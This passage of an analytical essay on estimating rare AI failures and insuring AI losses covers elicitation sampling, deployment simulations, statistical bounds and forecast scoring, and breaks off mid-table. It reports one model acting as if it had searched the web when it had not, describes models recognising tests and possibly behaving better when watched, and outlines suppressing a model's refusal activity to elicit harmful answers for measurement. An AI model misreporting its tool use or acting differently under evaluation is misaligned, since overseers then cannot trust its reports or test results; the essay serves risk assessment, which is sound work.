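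They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To make harmful answers more common, they partly removed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They sampled responses from this altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Altering the model too much would spoil the estimate, so they used an automatic search to choose how much to alter it, how much of the original to mix in, and at what point in a response to switch back to the original.

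The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failure. The experiments used five fairly small open models that don't reason at length before answering: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples, which is too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000.

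Liu and colleagues estimate rare failures without an altered model. Their method pauses a batch of responses partway through, groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, and devotes more of the remaining computation to the risky ones. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and five look risky. The method replaces those five with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.05, so each copy has a weight of 0.001. It thins the other 95 to 50, which share a weight of 0.95. If three of the risky copies and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of those three copies, 0.003.

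The estimate is right on average however the responses are grouped, because the copies always share the original weight. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. The analyst can also reuse the same responses after changing the definition of failure, whereas a model altered to produce one kind of failure may hardly ever produce another.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to produce the rare event and then apply the same kind of weights. They report results for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The models they tested have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use.

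### A probability depends on the queries

All of these methods can measure the response to a fixed query very precisely, but small changes to the query can greatly change the result. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to get round the safeguards. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest rewording.

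They also used their estimates to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test and the unseen set. The unseen set was also only about 2.3 times as large as the test.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of queries matters. Its method needs no access to a model's internals, so the researchers could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method builds prompts by choosing 40 tokens (words or parts of words) from a small model's vocabulary according to a fixed random rule. It then uses subset simulation to find prompts that produce increasingly extreme responses.

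The failure measured in both models was an excessively long response, which wastes computing power. The probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts from a different small model's vocabulary, the estimates for some open models changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an overlong response fell from 55% to 0.9%. They say their figures don't estimate how often the failures happen in real use. An insurer that multiplied one of these figures by a customer's yearly number of queries could easily be off by a factor of 100.

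### From the test to real use

The most direct evidence on whether test results carry over to real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next response. After the newer model's release, they compared its predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026.

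For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better on the rates that changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

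The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. They found that differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

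The assumption that test queries resemble later ones held up fairly well over a few months for common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, but this is weak evidence about rare failures, which may come from kinds of query that barely appear in the older conversations. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

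Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, the elicitation probabilities will be too low, and fitting a line to them will carry the error into the forecast. Simulations based on real conversations reduce this problem, since the model showed signs of recognising them as tests about as rarely as it did in real use.

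Users can also change what they ask once they learn what works, but Jones and colleagues assume that they don't. In the invented example, one query in 100,000 fails at least 6.6% of the time. If 10,000 people copy such a query, they should get about 660 harmful answers, compared with the original forecast of 0.62 for 100,000 queries. The developer may then update the model to block the query, which makes the old elicitation probabilities out of date as well. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, although changes to the developer's instructions may explain part of this.

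Agents are harder to test because they take many actions in a row. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, a task with 500 actions has about a 1 in 2,000 chance. This assumes failures are independent, but an agent that misreads an instruction early may repeat the mistake over hundreds of actions. Importance sampling also gets harder, because the weights multiply across turns. If the weight can vary twofold at each turn, the combined weight can vary about a thousandfold over ten turns.

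A test also has to reproduce the files, websites and other software that the agent uses, without letting an unreleased model damage real systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the results of the agent's actions, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked which of two sessions was real chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also use the original session, a copy of the code, past results and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic tests of agents therefore seem possible, at least for a developer with such detailed records.

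### Using test results with the example catalogue

Unlike an incident count, tests can measure the probability of failure separately from the amount of use and the chance of being recorded. Suppose businesses ran 10 billion tasks on AI systems in year 5 of the example catalogue, and tests show that the systems failed on one task in a million. That makes 10,000 failures. The catalogue has 20 losses above $10 million for that year, so about 1 failure in 500 led to a recorded loss of that size.

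Suppose the systems released for year 6 fail half as often in tests, while use triples. The expected number of failures is then 15,000, and if 1 in 500 still leads to a recorded loss above $10 million, the analyst should expect 30 such losses. This is about the same as the forecast from the fitted trend, but the analyst can check each of the assumptions behind it separately. If use only doubled, the forecast would be 20.

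The tests provide only the failure probability. The number of tasks has to come from usage data, and the share of failures that cost over $10 million, 1 in 500, comes from the catalogue. The probability that a loss above $10 million also exceeds $1 billion still depends on the severity curve fitted to the 53 recorded losses. Elicitation probabilities measure how likely a failure is, not how much it costs, so a steep rise in them from one query to the next doesn't imply a heavy tail of losses. If companies let the new systems approve payments that a person used to check, many more than 1 in 500 failures could cost over $10 million with no change in the test results.

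## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

The estimates so far all depend on models that could be wrong. An insurer or regulator may prefer a cruder statement that is harder to get wrong, such as an upper bound on how often severe incidents happen. A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that gives a number above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is. This guarantee still depends on assumptions about how the record was produced. Weaker assumptions give higher bounds, and if the assumptions are too weak, no bound can be given.

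### A constant harm rate

Suppose people have used an AI system for an exposure E without a single incident of some kind. If the harm rate h is constant and incidents are independent, the chance of such a clean record is exp(−hE). It equals 5% when

> hE = −log 0.05 ≈ 3

If E tasks have produced no incidents, the *rule of three* gives 3/E as a 95% upper bound on the harm rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time. For example, a million tasks without an incident give a bound of 3 per million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but we can't tell from a record without incidents. If the record contains one incident, the bound rises to 4.7/E, and with two it rises to 6.3/E.

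The rule bounds the rate of recorded incidents. If only half of all incidents reach the record, the bound on the harm rate doubles to 6/E.

### How far a self-driving car has to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To get the 95% bound down to that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The paper concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so test-driving couldn't prove the cars safe before their release.

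Ten years later, Waymo has driven about that far. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the company reported over 270 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July. But it drove those miles while running a taxi service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would not arrive before release.

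The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up that hit an empty Waymo. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates that crash to January 2025. A motorcyclist died in Arizona in 2025 after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in Dallas this August.

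The Dallas crash happened after the 270 million miles ended. With the other two crashes included, the bound is 6.3 / 270 million, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. Excluding them because the Waymo wasn't at fault lowers the bound to 1.1 but makes the comparison unfair, because the human rate includes deaths that the driver did nothing to cause.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a record without any is stronger evidence of safety than a record without deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would have expected human drivers to have 11 serious-injury crashes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 on Waymo's expected number, or 27% of the human figure. That is strong evidence if the human benchmark is right. However, Los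 Angeles may have been singled out partly because it had no such crashes, which would make the bound too low. Crash data for the county also include one suspected serious injury in 2026, which may have happened after the period Waymo's figures cover.

All of these bounds assume that the same unchanging driver drove all 270 million miles, but Waymo's software has changed. Its reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six this year, so the pooled record includes many miles by worse software. If that improvement carried over to fatal crashes, the bound is too high for today's cars, but it isn't guaranteed to hold after the next update. Waymo is also preparing to run without human drivers in four more cities and testing a new type of vehicle. If an analyst counted only the miles since the last major update, and these came to 50 million, the bound would be 6 deaths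 per 100 million miles even with no deaths recorded. That is more than five times the human rate.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is much harder to demonstrate. Under the rule of three, it would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

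*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines two ways to reduce the testing needed to show that such software is reliable enough. One is to fit a curve to the growing time between failures as engineers fix bugs, but that still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one can take over when another fails. The versions' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if they fail independently. Experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that a given set of versions fails independently would take as much testing as showing the program's reliability directly.

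The same problem arises when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another. Suppose the first model fails on one task in a million and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of the first model's failures, the expected rate is one undetected failure per billion tasks. If the monitor instead misses half of the failures because the same inputs confuse both models, the rate is one per 2 million tasks.

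*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s), which is only 50% when s equals t.

AI systems can accumulate exposure much faster than aircraft. At its reported volume, ChatGPT could handle 3 billion messages without a failure in just over a day. But it would handle another 3 billion in about the next day, and the upper bound on the expected number of failures among those would still be 3.

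### Adding evidence from outside the record

Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed a more constructive answer, *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a full probability distribution over possible harm rates, which nobody can justify in detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) requires only a limited belief from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some value, and then uses the worst distribution consistent with that belief.

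Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) treat the case in which the assessor has a probability θ that the system can't fail in the relevant way at all. For example, an agent may have no access to payment systems. If the system can fail, its harm rate could be anything. After a clean record with exposure E, the chance of at least one failure over the same exposure again is at most the largest value of

> (1 − θ) × v × (1 − v) / (θ + (1 − θ) × v), where v = exp(−hE)

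over all possible harm rates h. A very low rate would rarely cause a failure in the future, and a very high one would already have caused one. The worst rate is in between. With θ = 90%, it is the one that would have produced 0.72 failures on average during the record.

| Prior probability that the failure is impossible | Worst-case chance of failure before any record | Worst-case chance after a clean record, over the same exposure again |
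|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |

A clean record therefore reduces the worst-case chance to about a quarter of its earlier value if the assessor starts with 90% or 99% confidence, but does not reduce it if the assessor starts with no confidence.

The method is only as reliable as the reason for the prior confidence. A proof that an agent can't reach a payment system is a good reason, but a developer's general impression that a language model is safe is a weak one. Any update that gives the agent new permissions removes the basis for the original figure.

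### Use that keeps growing

When exposure grows quickly, even a long clean record is small compared with what comes next. Let next year's use be N, and suppose use grows by a factor g every year. Last year's use was then N/g, the year before's was N/g², and however far back the record goes, all past use adds up to at most

> N/g + N/g² + N/g³ + … = N/(g − 1)

The rule of three bounds the harm rate by 3 divided by past use. Multiplying by N gives the bound on next year's expected count:

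> 3 × N / (past use) ≥ 3(g − 1)

So the 95% bound never falls below 3(g − 1), even after a century without an incident.

| Growth in use | Lowest possible bound on next year's expected count | Corresponding chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50% a year | 1.5 | 78% |
| Doubling every year | 3 | 95% |
| 4.5-fold every year | 10.5 | almost 100% |

If use doubles yearly, next year will contain as much use as all previous years combined, so the bound is 3 incidents. If use is constant, the bound is 3 divided by the number of years without an incident, so it keeps falling. This method can guarantee an expected count below 0.01 only if use grows by less than about 0.3% a year. The last row uses the growth in Trout and colleagues' usage index for frontier AI.

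The record can rule out expected counts above these bounds, but the true expected count could still be close to zero. The bound is also smaller for a shorter forecast, because g is then the growth over the shorter period. If use doubles each year, the bound for the next month alone can fall to about 0.18. This favours permissions that expire monthly over annual ones.

In the example catalogue, no loss exceeded $1 billion in five years. If use grew by 50% a year, use in year 6 would be 58% as much as in those five years combined, and the bound for year 6 would be about 1.7 losses above $1 billion. The fitted model's estimate was lower, at 0.30, but it depends on the severity curve, which the bound doesn't use.

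### A harm rate that can change

The growth bound still assumes a constant harm rate. If next year's rate could be up to c times the average over past use, the bound is multiplied by c. If use doubles and c = 2, the bound becomes 6 incidents.

An analyst might instead limit how fast the rate can rise each year. Suppose it can grow by at most a factor r from one year to the next. Older use then counts for less, because the rate could have been much lower at the time. Past use from k years before the forecast year gets divided by rᵏ, and the lowest possible bound becomes

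> 3(gr − 1)

With use and the harm rate both able to double each year, that is 9 incidents.

The formula also works if the harm rate is sure to fall. Suppose the rate of a severe incident that has not yet happened were guaranteed to fall each year as fast as recorded incidents per unit of use fell in Trout and colleagues' data. With use growing 4.5-fold, gr would be about 2, and the bound would be about 3 instead of 10.5. If the rate were sure to fall as fast as use grew, the bound would eventually approach zero. But a fall in the rate of common incidents doesn't guarantee a fall in the rate of rare ones.

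If the harm rate can change by any amount, a record of past incidents can't put an upper bound on the future rate. A rate of zero until December and a very high one from January would be certain to produce a clean record through December. A guarantee therefore requires some reason, other than the count of past incidents, why the next system can't be much worse than the last.

### Kinds of incident not yet seen

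Next year's losses may include a kind that the catalogue doesn't contain. Suppose the analyst names one such kind in advance, for example an AI system shutting down a power grid, and let p be its share of all losses above $10 million. If p is constant and losses are independent, the chance that 53 losses include none of this kind is (1 − p)⁵³, which is 5% when p is 5.5%. The record is therefore compatible with a share of 5.5%, or about 1.7 of the 30 losses expected next year.

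Nothing in the catalogue limits how severe those losses would be. If they all exceeded $1 billion, the chance of at least one such loss next year would be 81%. The fitted model estimates 0.30 losses above $1 billion. Even a kind of loss that makes up only 1% of all losses would double that estimate if every loss of that kind exceeded $1 billion.

The 5.5% applies to one kind, or one group of kinds, chosen before looking at the record. All the unseen kinds together could make up a larger share. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts that share at the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events. If eight of the 53 losses were the only ones of their kind, the estimate would be that about 15% of future losses will be of kinds not yet seen. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the losses into kinds,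 and it still assumes that the mix of kinds doesn't change, though new uses of AI could change that mix within months.

### Severities close to the fitted curve

The next guarantees are for the exceedance probability, and they assume that losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) start with a fitted distribution and find the highest tail probability among all distributions within a given distance of it. The result depends heavily on how they measure distance.

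A common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which reflects how quickly one could tell from data that one distribution is true rather than another. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the distributions within even a tiny KL distance typically include some with an infinite mean or variance. They prefer *Rényi divergences* of order α above 1, which penalise large differences in the tail more heavily. The worst-case tail shape is then ξ × α/(α − 1), so setting α = 2 doubles the catalogue's ξ from 0.8 to 1.6.

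Here are the results for the catalogue with a distance of 0.05. For the KL divergence, 0.05 is about the smallest difference we could expect to detect from 53 losses.

| Assumption about severities | Exceedance probability at $1 billion | At $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted curve is exactly right | 0.0098 | 0.00003 |
| Within a Rényi distance of 0.05 (order 2) | 0.032 | 0.0013 |
| Within a KL distance of 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.010 |
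| Any distribution (95% bound from 53 losses) | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The last row comes from the calculation for unseen kinds, with "above $1 billion" or "above $100 billion" as the kind. At $1 billion, its value isn't much higher than 0.043, the top of the profile-likelihood interval for the fitted curve, so assuming a generalized Pareto curve lowers the worst-case figure only slightly. At $100 billion the assumption makes a very large difference, but the catalogue has no data at that level to check it.

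In Blanchet and Murthy's example, 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England give an estimated 100-year daily rainfall of 98.6 mm and a worst case of 132.2 mm. They also simulated values from a distribution with a jump, adding 50 to any value above 5. The usual 95% intervals were mostly far below the true 1-in-1,000 level, while the worst-case bound was above it. But they used the fact that the mean was finite to choose the order in that simulation.

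The distance is chosen by estimating how far the data are from the fitted curve, which is reasonable where there are data. But a sample with no losses above $1 billion can't show how far the curve is from the truth beyond that point, so the guarantee still depends on a judgement about the tail.

### Severities without a fitted curve

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, analyze the tail without fitting a curve. They assume only that the probability density is *convex* above some severity a, which means it flattens out as losses get larger and has no bumps. All the usual tail curves have this property. Their method requires three numbers: the share β of losses above a, the height η of the density at a, and its downward slope ν there.

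The density can't fall faster than a straight line with slope ν. At least the triangle under that line, with area η²/(2ν), therefore has to lie just above a. The rest of the tail can be arbitrarily far out:

> worst-case probability of exceeding a distant level = β − η²/(2ν)

If the catalogue's fitted curve is right up to $100 million, about 14.8% of losses exceed that amount. The triangle accounts for 4.1 percentage points of that, and the other 10.7 could all be losses above $1 billion. This upper bound is higher than the 5.5% bound that needs no assumption about shape, so assuming convexity doesn't improve the catalogue's bound at $1 billion.

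The convex bound is more useful close to the data. Lam and Mottet drew 200 values from a known distribution and estimated the probability of a value between 4 and 5, which was 0.0021. Their 95% bound was 0.0088, while the generalized Pareto fit gave an upper limit of 0.0011, about half the true value. They repeated the experiment 100 times for this range and five more distant ones. The 95% generalized Pareto intervals contained the true probability only 37% to 62% of the time, while the convex bounds held 94% to 100% of the time.

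The bounds can be extremely high, however. For values between 9 and 10, the average convex bound was about 660 times the true probability. For a reinsurance contract on Danish fire losses, the bound on the expected payment was 1.99 million kroner, while a generalized Pareto fit gave an interval of −0.03 to 0.23 million. Lam and Mottet recommend the Pareto fit to someone who only needs the order of magnitude, and their own method to someone who needs a guarantee.

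The density of AI losses would not be convex if some kind of failure always cost about the same. For example, if an outage at a major model provider typically cost $5 billion, the density would have a bump around $5 billion.

### Why the mean has no bound

Dropping the assumption about shape matters more for the mean loss. Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that no useful bound on the mean exists if we assume only that it is finite.

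The catalogue's severity curve has a mean of $110 million. If one loss in 10,000 were replaced with a loss of $10 trillion, the mean would rise to about $1.1 billion, but a sample of 53 losses would have a 99.5% chance of containing none of the $10 trillion losses. Making the huge losses both rarer and larger can raise the mean to any amount while making the change even harder to detect. A 95% upper bound on the mean that is valid for every such distribution must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time.

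Exceedance probabilities avoid this problem because they can't be larger than 1. An insurer can also avoid it by limiting what it pays. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 million per loss. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a 95% upper bound on the mean payment that is $8.4 million above the average payment for the 53 recorded losses. This bound doesn't require a severity curve, but it does assume that the losses are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones.

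### When the distribution shifts

*Conformal prediction* gives a range for the next observation without assuming a shape for the distribution. It does assume that observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. When the next loss is added to the catalogue's 53, it is then equally likely to take any of the 54 ranks, so it has a 1 in 54 chance of being the largest. Next year's 30 losses have a 30/83, or 36%, chance of including a loss larger than any in the catalogue. These probabilities are averages over all the catalogues that could have arisen, and may not hold for this particular one.

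No finite range can have a guaranteed chance of failure below 1/(n + 1), which is 1.9% for the catalogue. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes more generally that estimating smaller probabilities requires extrapolating beyond the sample. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) extrapolates with a generalized Pareto curve, which reintroduces the assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

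If AI systems are changing, the order of the losses does carry information. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much of the guarantee survives. They use the *total variation distance* between two distributions, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same event. If losses are independent, the chance that the next one falls outside the range is at most

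> α + 2 × (weighted average distance between past losses and the next one)

where α is the chance of failure without any shift. Giving recent losses more weight makes the average distance smaller. In a test on Australian electricity data, ordinary 90% ranges fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it.

The added term is a serious problem for rare events, as Barber and colleagues acknowledge. If the exceedance probability at $1 billion doubles from about 1% to 2%, the distributions may be only 0.01 apart. To allow for that shift, the bound adds as much as 2 percentage points to a tail probability of 1%.

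Weighting can't fully solve this. Suppose each loss counts ρ times as much as the one after it, and the distribution moves by at most ε with each loss. Their bound on the added term is 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is smaller when old losses count for less. But discounting old losses leaves fewer to work with, and a finite range is possible only if α is at least 1 − ρ, even with an endless record. The smallest total chance of failure that the bound can guarantee is therefore

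> (1 − ρ) + 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is lowest at 2√(2ε)

If the 1% probability doubled steadily over a year with 30 losses, ε would be at least about 1 in 3,000 and the best guarantee would be about 5%. A guarantee of 1% would require an ε of at most about 1 in 80,000.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) improves the bound in some cases by replacing total variation with the largest gap between two cumulative probability curves, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older bound allows coverage to fall by up to 2, which guarantees nothing because probabilities only go up to 1, while the new bound still supports a 90% range. But a doubling from 1% to 2% is a gap of at least 0.01 on this measure too.

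The analyst also has to know how large the shift is. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total variation distance impractical without the two probability densities, and nobody knows the density of next year's losses. Barber and colleagues say that if the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

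### Records kept by survivors

For risks of human extinction, researchers also dispute whether a clean record is evidence at all. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that such a record is misleading, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose a type of catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and observers survive it 10% of the time. Among the histories that still have observers, only 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, contain the catastrophe. Observers who took their own past as typical would therefore estimate the risk at 9% instead of 50%.

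In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the observers' survival isn't a reason to distrust the record. The observers know they are alive, and this is evidence that the risk is low. For example, the chance of lasting 100 years is 37% if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%, so survival is 2.7 times as likely under the lower risk. Ćirković and colleagues discard this evidence because they assume survival before looking at the record. Thomas's objection seems right, since there is no obvious reason to ignore something the observers know.

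Accepting this argument doesn't make the record reassuring about AI. Advanced AI has been in use for only a few years, its use is growing several-fold a year, and the systems keep changing, so the bounds that allow for growing use and a changing harm rate still apply. Ordinary survivorship bias can also affect records of smaller incidents, because a company that goes bankrupt after an AI failure may never report it.

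### The guarantees side by side

The catalogue figures are 95% bounds unless the table describes them differently.

| Assumption | Guarantee | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constant harm rate, and a 90% prior probability that the failure is impossible | At most a 2.6% chance of failure over as much use again, after a clean record | The confidence has no good basis, or an update makes the failure possible |
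| Constant harm rate, no incidents in exposure E | Harm rate at most 3/E | Software updates, new settings or unreported incidents |
| The same, with use growing by a factor g a year | Next year's expected count at most about 3(g − 1) after a long clean record | Use grows faster than expected |
| Harm rate rises by at most a factor r a year | Next year's expected count at most about 3(gr − 1) after a long clean record | A new system is much more dangerous than the last |
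| Constant mix of kinds of loss | A kind named in advance makes up at most 5.5% of losses, or 1.7 next year | People start using AI for new purposes |
| Severities within a Rényi distance of 0.05 of the fitted curve | Worst-case exceedance probability of 0.032 at $1 billion | The tail differs from the curve where there are no data |
| Convex density above $100 million, with its starting values known | Worst-case exceedance probability of 0.107 at $1 billion | One kind of failure has a typical very large cost |
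| One unchanging severity distribution of any shape | Exceedance probability at most 0.055 at $1 billion, and no bound on the mean | Severity changes over time, or one cause produces many losses |
| Severity distribution moves by at most ε with each loss | A finite range for the next loss, with a chance of failure no lower than 2√(2ε) | The distribution jumps, or nobody can estimate ε |
| No limit on how the future differs from the past | None | |

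## Checking tail forecasts against what happened

For the example catalogue, the fitted model gives a 26% chance of a loss above $1 billion in year 6. If year 6 passes without one, that will be weak evidence about the model, since a forecast of 5% or even 0% would have fitted the result better. Researchers who study terrorism, war and data breaches have the same problem, but their records are longer and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

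### How long a test takes

Suppose a forecaster claims that some kind of disaster happens once in 100 years, at a constant rate. The chance of at least one in the next five years is then

> 1 − exp(−5/100) ≈ 4.9%

If a disaster happens within a period in which the claimed rate gave it at most a 5% chance, an analyst can reject the claim as too low at the 5% level. Showing that a claimed rate is too high takes much longer. If the claim is one disaster in 20 years, the chance of n years without one is exp(−n/20), which falls below 5% only after about 60 years. The rule of three gives the same figure, since it puts the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate at about 3/n after n years without a disaster.

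The five-year test detects an error quickly only if a disaster happens to occur in that time. If the true rate is one in 20 years, five times the claimed one in 100, the chance of a disaster within five years is 22%, so the test usually misses the error. A ten-year test is even less likely to detect it. Under the claimed rate, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 9.5%, so rejecting the claim takes two disasters, and the chance of two or more at the true rate is only 9%. The analyst needs about 110 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting this fivefold error.

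The analyst also has to choose the five years in advance. Even if the claim is correct, a century has a 63% chance of containing at least one disaster, and anyone can afterwards pick a five-year period that includes it.

A forecast of growth is easier to refute than a forecast of a constant rate. In the catalogue, the fitted trend implies 3.9 losses above $1 billion over years 6 to 10. If that trend is right, the chance of seeing no such loss is 9% by the end of year 9 and 2% by the end of year 10. Rejecting a forecast of a constant 20 losses a year above $10 million would take about 15 years without a billion-dollar loss.

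Testing many forecasts together also saves time. If a forecaster claims that 20 unrelated events will each happen once every 20 years on average, three years without any of these events are enough to reject the claims as a set. But 20 kinds of AI failure may be related if they all depend on the same few models.

### What can be tested sooner

The analyst can start with a lower threshold. The catalogue's model implies about 4.5 losses above $100 million in year 6. If the model is right, there is a 1.1% chance of no such losses and a 1.7% chance of ten or more, so either result would be good evidence against the model after a single year.

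A count near 4.5 would be much weaker evidence about losses above $1 billion. The severity curves considered earlier with ξ = 0.3 and ξ = 1.2 give the same share of losses above $100 million, but their probabilities of a loss above $1 billion differ almost 40-fold.

The gap between the forecasts we can test and the ones that matter can be far wider than that. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff extrapolates from "critical" AI incidents to the chance that a current AI system kills 8 billion people. His estimates run from zero to 0.104% over 50 years, and he calls the fit tenuous and poor. Rejecting the highest estimate as too high would take more than 140,000 years without an extinction. An incident record can't test a number like that, but it can test the same curve's forecasts of much smaller incidents.

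Another early test is *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's intervals. Someone who gives 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten. With ten forecasts, it takes at least four misses to reject the claimed coverage, and a forecaster whose true coverage is only 70% has a 35% chance of missing that many. With 30 forecasts, it takes at least seven misses, and the same forecaster has an 84% chance of reaching that number. The published backtest of AI Incident Database counts had only three forecasts. Quarterly forecasts for four kinds of incident would produce 30 in about two years, although forecasts that all fail for the same reason provide less evidence.

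### Scoring a forecast against a baseline

To compare two forecasts, the analyst needs a *proper scoring rule*, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. Some natural rules aren't proper. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance each year. A forecaster who always says 5% has an average absolute error of 9.5 percentage points, while one who always says 0% has an average error of 5 points. Scoring by absolute error rewards people for denying that rare disasters can happen. Scoring forecasts only after a disaster isn't proper either, because it rewards people for always predicting one.

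The *Brier score*, which is the squared error, is proper, but it barely separates these two forecasters, whose average scores are 0.0475 and 0.05. The *logarithmic score* is the log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is also proper, and it gives the 0% forecaster a score of minus infinity after a single disaster.

Even a good scoring rule can take many years to favor the better forecast. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5% a year, and one forecast says 5% while another says 1%. On the logarithmic score, the 1% forecast gains 0.04 on the 5% forecast in each year without a disaster and loses 1.6 in a year with one. After ten years, the 1% forecast has a 60% chance of being ahead.

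Yearly counts give faster results. In the backtest below, the trend model forecasts each year in the example catalogue using only the years before it. The baseline assumes each year will have the same expected count as the year before. Both use Poisson probabilities around their forecasts.

| Year | Recorded losses | Trend forecast | Baseline forecast | Probability of the recorded count, trend | Probability of the recorded count, baseline |
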